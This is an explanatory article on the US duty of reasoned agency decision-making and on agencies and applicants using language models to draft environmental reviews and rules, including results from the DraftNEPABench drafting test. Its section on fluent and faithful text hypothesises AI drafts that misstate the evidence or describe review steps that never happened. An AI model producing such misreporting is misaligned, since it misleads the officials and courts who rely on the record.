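# AI-drafted regulatory analyses and the duty of reasoned decision-making in United States law

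## What must an agency show to justify a decision?

US federal agencies make rules, grant permits and approve projects under powers that Congress has given them by statute. People harmed by such a decision can often challenge it in court. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its choice, not whether it chose well. Lawyers call this the agency's duty of reasoned decision-making. According to *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, a 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review by the administrative law scholar Richard Pierce, courts have applied this duty for over a century.

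Agencies meet this duty mostly in writing, and some have begun to draft their documents with language models, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. A court can set a decision aside if the reasons in the final document are inadequate or do not match the evidence the agency had, whether a person or a language model wrote the first draft.

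### Agencies, rules and lawsuits

An agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is a government body that carries out statutes. A rule is a general requirement with the force of law that an agency writes under authority from Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and how courts review agency actions. Its usual procedure for making rules is called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons, which must answer the significant comments.

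*Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case that arose from a long dispute over car safety, shows the steps in rescinding a rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without requiring them to do anything. Carmakers could use either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In February 1981 a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the matter, citing the car industry's difficulties. Two months later the department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to rescind the requirement. After taking written comments and holding public hearings, it issued a final rule that rescinded the requirement, with a statement of its reasons.

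The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to conduct an environmental review before they decide on a major action, which may be their own project or a permit for someone else's. The review is a study of how the proposed action would affect its surroundings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) sets out the main conditions for suing over an agency's decision. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a court can remedy. The action must be final, so plaintiffs usually cannot challenge a draft. In an environmental case, the injury can be to a person's recreation or enjoyment of a landscape, but a purely economic loss falls outside the interests that NEPA protects. An organisation may sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone and the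 case fits its purposes. Courts also generally expect plaintiffs to have raised their objections during the comment period, unless the flaw was so obvious that nobody needed to point it out.

### The *State Farm* test

Under section 706 of the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Lawyers call this arbitrary-and-capricious review. Those words give judges little guidance, but the Supreme Court explained what they require in the case that insurance companies brought against NHTSA's rescission. It held that an agency must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its ...", with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court then listed four ways a rule would normally fail. The example under the second comes from the case, and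 the others are invented.

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A car-safety agency drops a standard because its head wants to help a manufacturer in his home state.
2. The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. NHTSA withdrew the passive-restraint requirement without considering a rule that required airbags alone.
3. The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. A wildlife agency writes that a fish population is stable when every survey in its files shows a decline.
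4. The explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it. A water agency forecasts that a growing town will use no water at all by next year.

In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded that the requirement would cost about $1 billion and might do little for safety. The Court unanimously found that this reasoning counted against detachable belts but did not weaken the case for airbags. NHTSA still accepted that airbags worked, yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed requiring them.

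The justices split five to four over whether NHTSA's reasons for its decision on detachable belts were adequate. The agency had said that it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts showed use more than doubling, but the agency objected that those cars would not start with the belt undone and that their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that this was a judgement for NHTSA to make. But it faulted the agency for overlooking that a detached automatic belt, once reconnected, goes on working by itself, so the inertia that keeps people from buckling an ordinary belt would here favour use. The majority added that an agency may act under uncertainty but cannot simply recite "substantial uncertainty" as its justification. Justice Rehnquist, for the four dissenters on this issue, thought the explanation "by no means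 a model" but still adequate. He also argued that a change of administration is a legitimate reason for an agency to reappraise its rules, a point Pierce (2026) highlights in the longer version of his essay.

The test is less strict than the four ways to fail it suggest. A court may not substitute its own judgement for the agency's, and it will uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can follow the agency's reasoning. An agency also does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative. In *State Farm*, the agency had to discuss airbags because the existing standard already named them as one of two ways to comply.

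### Reasons given at the time

Lawyers defending the rescission gave the Court reasons for rejecting an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of public hostility. The Court refused to weigh these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it made its decision. A reason supplied only after the decision is called a post hoc rationalisation.

The rule that an agency cannot defend a decision with reasons it did not rely on at the time goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that would convert other holders' preferred shares into stock of the new company but give the managers back only what they had paid,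 with interest. It found no fraud or concealment, but said that courts of equity already forbade such purchases by people in a position of trust. The Supreme Court found no such prohibition in the precedents. The Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule in any case. Perhaps it did, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order, and the Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

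Courts hold agencies to the reasons they gave, but they are more lenient with other public bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a Yale Law Journal article, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a correct judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. The *Chenery* majority explained that agencies are different because Congress gave them the policy judgment, so a court that filled in the missing reason would be making the agency's decision for it.

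Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough. He wrote that the Supreme Court could make the Commission "use more words", but he found it hard to imagine what more words would add. His objection is fair if the rule is considered as a formality. The best reply is that the rule requires an agency to have an actual ground for its decision before anyone sues, because the agency must state it by then.

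*Chenery* limits which reasons a court may consider, and *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) addresses the evidence the court tests them against. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis, which would destroy 26 acres of it. By statute he could do so only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative route, but he issued no findings on whether there was one. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government filed affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had considered the matter properly. The lower courts decided the case on those affidavits. The Supreme Court called them post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the "full administrative record", the material the Secretary had in front of him when he decided.

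The administrative record consists of the materials that the agency considered, directly or indirectly, when it made its decision. Judges normally review only this record and do not hold a new trial, so an agency usually cannot justify a decision with a study it found afterward.

*Overton Park* also limits how far a court will look behind an agency's documents. Judges presume that officials did their job properly (the presumption of regularity), although the Court said that this does not shield a decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". They usually avoid questioning officials about how they made up their minds. If the agency made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court will allow such questions. In *Overton Park* there were no such findings, so testimony from the officials might have been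 the only way to learn what they had considered. Ordinarily, courts rely on the written explanation as the account of the decision-maker's thinking.

### When an agency changes its mind

New administrations often reverse old policies, so an agency's earlier documents can become evidence against it. For years the FCC did not treat a single, fleeting expletive on television as a breach of the ban on indecent broadcasting, but in 2004 it announced that one could be enough. A federal appeals court rejected the new policy, partly because it expected an agency changing its policy to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new rule served the statute at least as well. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009).

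The majority in *Fox* held that a change of policy does not by itself call for stricter review. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position; it may not depart from a policy without saying so or ignore rules that are still in effect. It must have good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to persuade a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. A more detailed explanation is sometimes necessary, for example if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. A drafter therefore has to know the agency's earlier positions and findings. Someone who writes that a chemical is harmless, unaware that the agency found the opposite ten years earlier, will leave out the explanation that *Fox* requires.

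In *Fox*, the Supreme Court was more lenient about missing data. It distinguished evidence that an agency could readily have obtained, as in *State Farm*, from evidence that nobody could obtain, such as a controlled experiment that exposes children to swearing.

Courts now use a short formula from a later FCC case. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* reports that in April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's decision to repeal or modify three limits on media ownership. The FCC had concluded that the limits were obsolete because technology and the way Americans get their news had changed. According to the legal journalist Amy Howe, Justice Kavanaugh applied the standard that agency action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained". A decision must meet both requirements, however sensible it is or however well the agency explains it.

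### What NEPA adds

Agencies take over 100,000 actions a year that are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the depth of review depends on the likely effects. About 95% or more fall under a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally have no significant effect and so need no detailed study. Around 4% get an environmental assessment, a document of up to 75 pages in which the agency works out whether significant effects are likely. At most 1% need an environmental impact statement (EIS), the most detailed review, which Congress has generally limited to between 150 and 300 pages and two years of work. The current statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, also requires an EIS to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives", including the harm that might follow from doing nothing.

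The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to take a "hard look" at the environmental consequences of a project. The agency may then go ahead with a damaging project if it concludes that other benefits outweigh the damage. NEPA prescribes a procedure but no particular result. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to these reviews, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), they defer substantially to the agency on what to study and in how much detail.

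Because NEPA governs only the process, the quality of the document matters a good deal, and in 2023 Congress added two requirements for it to the statute. In FindLaw's copy of the statute, section 4332(2)(D) of title 42 requires agencies to ensure the "professional integrity, including scientific integrity", of the analysis in an environmental document. This requirement applies to environmental assessments as well as full environmental impact statements. Section 4332(2)(E) requires agencies to "make use of reliable data and resources". Neither provision makes an exception for text that a contractor or a machine drafted.

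### Fluent text and faithful text

All of these doctrines treat a document from the time of the decision as a sign of the thinking behind it. That inference was always imperfect, but it had some practical support because a person who wrote 150 pages about a river crossing usually had to read about the river.

A language model weakens the inference from a written explanation to the reasoning behind it. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If asked why the agency rejected the southern route, it can produce a plausible paragraph whether the agency rejected that route for the reason given, rejected it for some other reason, or never looked at it. Models can work through difficult problems, so there is sometimes reasoning behind the text, but the prose reads much the same either way. Justice Black's worry about "more words" has more force now that they take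 almost no effort to produce.

Beyond fluency, a draft needs *record fidelity* and *procedural faithfulness*. Courts use neither term, but both follow from the cases. A document has record fidelity if every factual statement in it traces to a source in the administrative record that supports it. It has procedural faithfulness if it has record fidelity, treats contrary evidence and comments fairly, and gives a true account of the steps taken.

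| Part of procedural faithfulness | Where the law asks for it | A draft that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record fidelity | *Overton Park* (review on the record); *State Farm* (no explanation counter to the evidence); NEPA (scientific integrity, reliable data) | It cites a traffic count for a figure that the count does not contain |
| Fair treatment of contrary evidence and comments | *State Farm* (important aspects of the problem); *Fox* (earlier findings and reliance); NEPA's hard look; the duty to answer significant comments | It describes two surveys that found no decline in a species and omits the one that did |
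| A true account of the steps taken | *Chenery* (the grounds on which the agency acted); *Overton Park* (no rationalisations after the fact) | It states that staff compared three routes when they compared one |

NHTSA's rule would still have failed even if the agency had a sound source for every sentence it wrote about detachable belts, because it did not discuss airbags. A checker who verifies a draft line by line will not find that kind of omission.

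Procedural faithfulness is stricter than the APA in one respect. Section 706 requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so they will rarely set aside a decision over one unsupported sentence on a side issue. An agency can also be procedurally faithful, reporting its evidence and steps with complete honesty, and still lose because it weighed a factor that Congress had ruled out or drew a conclusion that no reasonable person would draw.

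Courts are least able to enforce the requirement that an agency truthfully describe the steps it took. If a final document describes a comparison of routes that the agency never made, a judge who presumes regularity and reads only the record may have no way to notice. *Overton Park* allows a court to question the officials after a strong showing of bad faith, but a challenger would first need some sign that the account was false, which a well-written draft would not provide.

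## What are agencies using language models to write?

Agencies have used AI for years to sort public comments. Using language models to draft documents is newer, and in late 2026 most of that work was still in testing or development. Government laboratories and funding bodies describe their environmental tools openly, but most of what outsiders know about AI-drafted rules comes from leaks, unnamed staff and records requests.

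| Who runs it | What it does | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Various agencies | Sorts and groups public comments | In use for years |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for the Energy Department and others | Searches old environmental reviews, sorts comments, drafts sections of new reviews | In testing, with about 750 users across its tools |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | Drafts environmental assessments for broadband projects | Funded in June 2026 |
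| Army Corps of Engineers and Coast Guard | Handles permit applications and their files | Funded in June 2026 |
| Department of Transportation | Drafts rules with Google's Gemini | Planned; one unpublished draft reported |
| Department of Government Efficiency, at the housing department | Picks regulations to delete and drafts the rules that would delete them | Tried in 2025; no published rule traced to it |

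### Sorting comments

A proposed rule can attract thousands of comments, and the agency has to find and answer the significant ones. Software now quickly sorts the comments by topic. Contractors used to do this by photocopying the comments and cutting them up, according to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation who spoke on a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

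Some projects go beyond sorting comments. The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates environmental reviews of large infrastructure projects, pays for new technology at other agencies. A Permitting Council (2024) fact sheet lists a project at the Department of the Interior to use AI in collecting, synthesising and analysing the millions of comments on NEPA reviews. Staff can still find a comment that software has sorted wrongly, but if they read only a synthesis, they may never see the comment itself.

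Officials could also filter comments on purpose. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the same panel that officials might ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. His example was hypothetical but drew on a real episode in 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had ChatGPT judge whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. They told it to answer in under 120 characters for each grant.

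### Drafting environmental reviews

The most developed drafting tools belong to PermitAI, a project that the Energy Department began in 2023 with its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Slides from the laboratory's *PermitAI* presentation describe a collection of more than 140,000 past NEPA documents and several related tools. SearchNEPA finds documents and ChatNEPA answers questions about them. CommentNEPA splits letters from the public into separate comments, summarises them and sorts them by topic. WriteNEPA drafts sections of environmental assessments and impact statements. It generates a skeleton, fills in the blanks from sources chosen beforehand, and checks the draft against authorised sources.

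The laboratory counts about 750 testers, up from 20 at the start, at agencies that include the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers. More than 700 people have tested the search tool, so the total is a poor guide to how many are drafting with WriteNEPA. The claimed savings vary by task. The laboratory advertises efficiency gains of up to 50% for NEPA specialists, which matches its figure for research in old documents. It reports an average saving of 94% for processing comments, which excludes writing the responses. For drafting, 19 experts estimated a saving of at most about 15% of the time it takes to write a section of an impact statement.

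Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* web page describes the tools as still in development and testing. The laboratory says they will "support, not replace" expert review, and that drafts will include citations for experts to verify. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an advocacy group, wants public oversight of the project because agencies may use it to review mines, power plants and data centres. The group also thinks a searchable archive of past reviews could help the public.

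The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, has a tool for projects that may qualify for a categorical exclusion. According to NTIA (2026), state staff fill in questionnaires, a state official certifies a draft decision memo, and NTIA reviews the memo before the tool returns the final version. The agency's head, Arielle Roth, expected 95% of the programme's projects to qualify for a categorical exclusion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025).

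A second tool, now in development, would draft environmental assessments for projects that do not qualify. The Permitting Council (2026) announced $2.8 million for it in June and gave two forecasts of its benefits. The first is that the tool could shorten an assessment by 30 to 60 days and cut costs by up to half. The second, which the council attributed to NTIA, is that it would save three to six weeks, or about 15–20% of the time.

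It is unclear how much of an assessment this tool would write. The council's announcement refers to "automating EA drafting", but its executive director, Emily Domenech, said in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) that the tool would draft the pieces that are "always the same". The legal risk depends on which account is right. A standard paragraph about what a statute requires is easy to check once and reuse, but a paragraph about whether a line of poles would disturb a particular wetland has to match the evidence for that site.

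Domenech said she did not fear lawsuits over decisions made by AI, because the tools would not replace staff review. That is a fair answer to the objection that a machine granted the permit, but it does not help an agency whose staff approved a document with errors.

In the same round of funding, the Army Corps received $7.1 million for a system that would bring its permit work together and automate routine tasks. The Corps expects to save more than 42,000 staff hours a year, the equivalent of 21 full-time employees. The Coast Guard received $4.8 million for bridge permits, partly so that AI can scan documents and file them in the administrative record. Much of this is ordinary office software, and Domenech's example was replacing PDFs with online forms. In August, the Permitting Council (2026) announced its next grant, $5.85 million to combine two agencies' data on endangered species, but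 did not describe that project as AI.

The Interior Department has a general policy on human review. Its Order 3444, on AI, is dated 17 September 2025 (Department of the Interior, *Secretary's Orders*), and Secretary Doug Burgum launched it publicly on 30 September (Richards, 2025, *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*). According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the order requires a "human-in-the-loop" and credits AI with already streamlining environmental reviews. The department's chief AI officer also promised "meaningful human oversight" and the ability to intervene (McMaster, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*). These phrases could describe practices as different as a biologist opening every survey that a draft cites and a manager approving 80 pages after reading the summary.

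### Drafting rules

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. The presenter entered a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to invite comment on a rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing regulations. He showed little concern about invented content, since staff would be there to catch it.

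A staff member recalled that he also called most of what goes into the preambles of these documents "word salad". An agency gives its reasons and answers comments in the preamble, so courts examine that part most closely under *State Farm*.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." Accepting "good enough" rules can be defended, since courts do uphold decisions "of less than ideal clarity" and delay also does harm. But Zerzan added, "We're flooding the zone," which suggests he cared more about the number of rules than about how well the department explained each one.

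It is unclear how far the plan has gone. One staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

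DOGE built its tool mainly to repeal rules. In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, it proposed that AI examine about 200,000 federal regulations and predicted that about half could be eliminated. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was the test case. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later used a records request to obtain instructions and slides, which were published as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The name SweetREX refers to Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate.

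SweetREX produces a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation and a finding on whether a statute requires that section. Policy staff agree or disagree with each finding, and lawyers review the results. The tool then drafts a proposed rule and a direct final rule, which is a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. After the comment period ends, it groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the tool emails a complete draft within minutes.

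DOGE told HUD that its policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions", but the instructions treat elimination as "the default case". A reviewer has to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only about one to justify deleting a section that the tool would keep. A reviewer who agrees with both a deletion and the tool's rationale does not have to write a reason. In that case, the explanation in the draft rule comes from the model, and it is hard to say whose reasons a court would be reviewing under *Chenery*.

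DOGE claimed that all this would save 93% of the labour. Its slide lists 10 hours per section for lawyers to draft a proposal, 10 to analyse more than 100,000 comments and 10 to draft the final rule, compared with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours with the tool. Those figures give a saving of 96%; the 93% fits the figures of 36 and 2.4 hours in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*. The Daily Beast could not establish how DOGE had arrived at its number. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even on rules that the department was rushing. An unrealistic baseline suggests that nobody had timed the work, though it does not prove that the percentage is too high.

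HUD used the tool to some extent. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections there in under two weeks. But FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations, and HUD's public AI inventory does not list the tool. Details can be hard to get even when an agency acknowledges a tool. In September 2026, two groups appealed the EPA's refusal to release impact assessments of its high-impact AI tools, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

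### Text from applicants and contractors

Agencies can also receive AI-written text from outside. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to have procedures that let applicants prepare their own environmental assessments and impact statements. The Interior Department already accepted assessments from applicants, and its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed that they may now prepare full impact statements. A mining company can therefore pay a consultant to draft the environmental study of its own mine, and the consultant can use a language model to write it.

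Nobody has published a count of how often this happens, but the tools are available. Beveridge & Diamond describes both public and private actors as bringing AI into the NEPA process, and advises businesses to supervise and document its use. Industry and consulting firms make up about 20% of the users who downloaded PermitAI's document collection. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory now plans search functions that would help companies prepare permit documents faster, according to its *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

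Even when an agency promises to keep a human in the loop, the official who receives a 150-page study may not know which parts a model drafted or whether the consultant opened the sources. The applicant wants the permit, so it has little reason to look hard for contrary evidence that the model left out. The agency is still responsible for the study's scientific integrity.

### The case for using them

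The usual argument for these tools is that agency reviews are slow. *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the EPA puts the average time for an environmental impact statement at about four years, against a two-year deadline. Agencies also have fewer people to do the work. ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, within about a year after January 2025. Jill Springer, NTIA's permitting chief, said that many permitting agencies "have lost a lot of staff" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Permitting Staff Reduced, Says NTIA Permitting Chief Jill Springer*).

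The volume of work is large, but most of it does not involve long documents. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) reports that 91% of energy-related actions in the PermitAI collection fall under a categorical exclusion. Help with drafting full reviews therefore matters for a small share of decisions, though these include the projects with the largest effects. Even for full reviews, writing each section 15% faster would not shorten a four-year review to two years, because a review also has to wait for field surveys, other agencies and public comments.

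The staff losses are a reason to automate first drafts, but they also make the drafts harder to check. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told ProPublica that the departure of subject-matter experts made the Transportation Department's plan especially problematic. The promised human review requires remaining staff who know enough about a subject, such as gas pipelines, to notice errors in a fluent draft.

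## How good are AI drafts of environmental reviews?

Agencies promise that staff will check what a language model drafts, so it matters how much is wrong with a typical draft. The best evidence is a test that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built with OpenAI. AI systems wrote their own versions of sections from published environmental impact statements, and models and human experts graded the drafts. The experts rated the best system's drafts as mostly correct and the other systems' drafts as only partially correct. All the systems date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

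### The drafting test

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes a test of 102 tasks from 22 published impact statements. The statements cover projects such as geothermal plants, ecosystem restoration and the disposal of mine waste. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the paper passed peer review and the team presented it at a computing conference in May 2026.

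Nineteen experts in fields from biology to law, all of whom had drafted impact statements, wrote the tasks. Each chose published sections in their own field and wrote an instruction and a grading rubric for each one. The instruction describes the project, lists the reference documents behind the published section, sets out what the draft should contain, and ends with criteria for success. The published sections served as answer keys and average 1,266 words and six references.

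Three commercial agents attempted the tasks: OpenAI's Codex CLI (running the model GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, for example searching files and revising its own draft. Their makers designed these agents for programming, but the same skills help with any task that involves a folder full of documents.

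For comparison, the researchers also ran the three models with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler method in which software fetches the passages that best match the instruction and the model writes the section from them. With RAG, the model cannot go back to the documents if a number is missing. Because both methods used the same models, the comparison mostly shows how much working in steps helps.

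GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted as model judges, grading the drafts from 1 to 5 with the experts' rubrics. A 5 means fully correct and complete, a 4 mostly correct with minor omissions, a 3 partially correct with moderate omissions or unclear passages, a 2 incomplete or with several factual errors, and a 1 seriously flawed, irrelevant or missing. The rubrics contain more than 350 criteria, which the researchers sorted into accuracy, clarity, references and structure.

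### One task from instruction to grade

One task comes from the impact statement for the Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program. The agent has to describe land use and visual resources (roughly, what people can see) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The description belongs in the "affected environment" part of a statement, which records conditions before the project so that later sections can estimate what would change.

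The references include a 1986 Bureau of Land Management handbook on rating how strongly a structure contrasts with its surroundings. The instruction is to write five paragraphs, the second of which must cover the geology, the vegetation and what the public can see of the facility, including its lights at night. The success criteria also include short definitions and a map.

The agent works without feedback. It starts with a plan and a file for notes. It converts the reference PDFs to text, searches them for the facts it needs and extracts figures. Then it writes the section, checks it for completeness and saves the final version.

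The rubric for this task has nine criteria. One covers whether the five paragraphs are present and in the right order, one covers references, one covers tone, and the other six cover accuracy. For example, a judge has to check the acreage, access, vegetation and nearest off-site receptor for an area called TA-55, and whether the draft applies the Bureau's contrast ratings to the right parts of the site. The agent produces five drafts per task, and each model judge scores every draft five times and gives reasons, so that one lucky attempt does not decide the result.

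An average over such criteria can hide a serious error. Suppose a draft earns a 5 on eight of them but a 2 on the facts about TA-55, because it puts the nearest members of the public several miles too far away. Its average would still be about 4.7. If a later section relied on that distance to estimate the public's exposure in an accident, the error could undermine the whole analysis.

### Clear prose, weaker facts

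The table gives the scores from all three model judges combined.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 with RAG | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with RAG | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
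| Gemini 2.5 Pro with RAG | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

The RAG drafts scored above 4 for clarity and below 2 for accuracy. The combined clarity scores are somewhat higher than a plain average of the three judges' scores, but the gap between clarity and accuracy is wide either way. A reviewer who judged these drafts by their clarity would have had almost no warning that the facts were poor.

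Every agent beat every RAG system overall. Structure improved most, by about two points, and each agent scored roughly one to two points higher on accuracy than the same model with RAG. Citations improved much less. Codex CLI scored only 0.19 points higher on references than GPT-5 with RAG, and Gemini CLI scored lower than the same model with RAG. Working in steps evidently helps a model cover what the instruction asks for, but it does not ensure that the model cites the right document for each fact.

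All three judges ranked Claude Code first, Codex CLI second and Gemini CLI third. GPT-5 therefore ranked a competitor's drafts above those of Codex CLI, which runs on GPT-5, so judges' bias towards their own models does not explain the ranking. Codex CLI came second even though its developer, OpenAI, helped to design the test and one of OpenAI's employees co-wrote the paper.

The agents' scores held steady or rose on the sections that take people the most effort, where the researchers had expected them to fall. For example, the Gemini judge gave Claude Code 3.82 on the easiest sections and 4.27 on the hardest. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks may come with more structure and clearer constraints. If so, the experts who wrote the longer instructions had already done some of the difficult thinking.

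### Model judges and human experts

Experts graded drafts for 25 of the tasks without knowing which agent had produced each one. For each task and agent, they received only the draft that the model judges had scored highest out of five. Their scores therefore describe an agent's better drafts rather than its typical ones, although an agency could select drafts the same way at little expense.

The experts gave Claude Code 4.10 overall, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. The paper describes their ranking as consistent with that of the model judges, but the two agree only on first place. All three model judges ranked Codex CLI above Gemini CLI. With 25 tasks and a small gap, the difference may be due to chance.

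On average, a model judge's score for a draft was 0.54 to 0.86 points above or below the expert's, depending on the judge and the agent. Over many drafts, such errors partly cancel out, so model judges can tell a much better system from a worse one. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular draft is good enough for an agency to sign, because an error of 0.86 points is almost the whole distance between "mostly correct" and "partially correct".

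Model judges were stricter than experts on accuracy, possibly in part because the agents could search the web and sometimes found newer information than the published section contained. A model judge could mark such a difference as an error, but the researchers had told the experts to accept newer information where appropriate.

Each expert graded drafts for a task they had written, which could have biased the scores. As a check, outside experts graded 33 of the drafts. Their overall scores were close to the original graders' scores, but they were stricter on accuracy and more lenient on structure and references. An expert working for a plaintiff would have even more reason to look for factual errors.

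### What the experts found wrong

The experts' comments explain some of the scores. Gemini CLI followed the outlines and kept a professional tone, but it put data in the wrong places, was vague about geography and made mistakes in its citations. It also tended to use generic NEPA language that could describe almost any project. This can be a legal problem, since a court looking for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision will not find one in such language.

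Codex CLI wrote concisely, and some of its sections were usable with almost no changes. Others needed so much revision that an expert would have spent less effort writing them without AI. It repeatedly had problems combining data from several sources and citing them correctly.

Claude Code made the best use of data and references. In several cases, experts thought its draft was as good as the published section or better. They also found occasional data errors and complained that the drafts were long, which matters because Congress has limited the length of impact statements.

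Acharya and colleagues found that some published sections were flawed too, because they lacked citations or relied on outdated regulations. The paper gives no scores for the published sections, so it is hard to tell how a score of 4.10 compares with the work of an ordinary human drafter.

Experts also found that agents, particularly Claude Code, were best suited to describing existing conditions in less complex areas, such as air quality. Quality varied more in sections that required combining data closely or making an analytical judgement. This seems to conflict with the model judges' scores, which did not fall on harder tasks. But the difficulty ratings measured how much effort a section takes a person, and a long section can take days without requiring much judgement.

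### Do the drafts save time?

The estimate that agents could cut drafting time by up to about 15% comes from this project. According to OpenAI (2026), the 19 experts found that agents "have the potential" to save as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection. The paper reports how long the agents took per task (about 8 minutes for Codex CLI, 12 for Claude Code and 14 for Gemini CLI), but it does not report a timed comparison of people working with and without an agent, so the estimated saving appears to rest on the experts' opinion.

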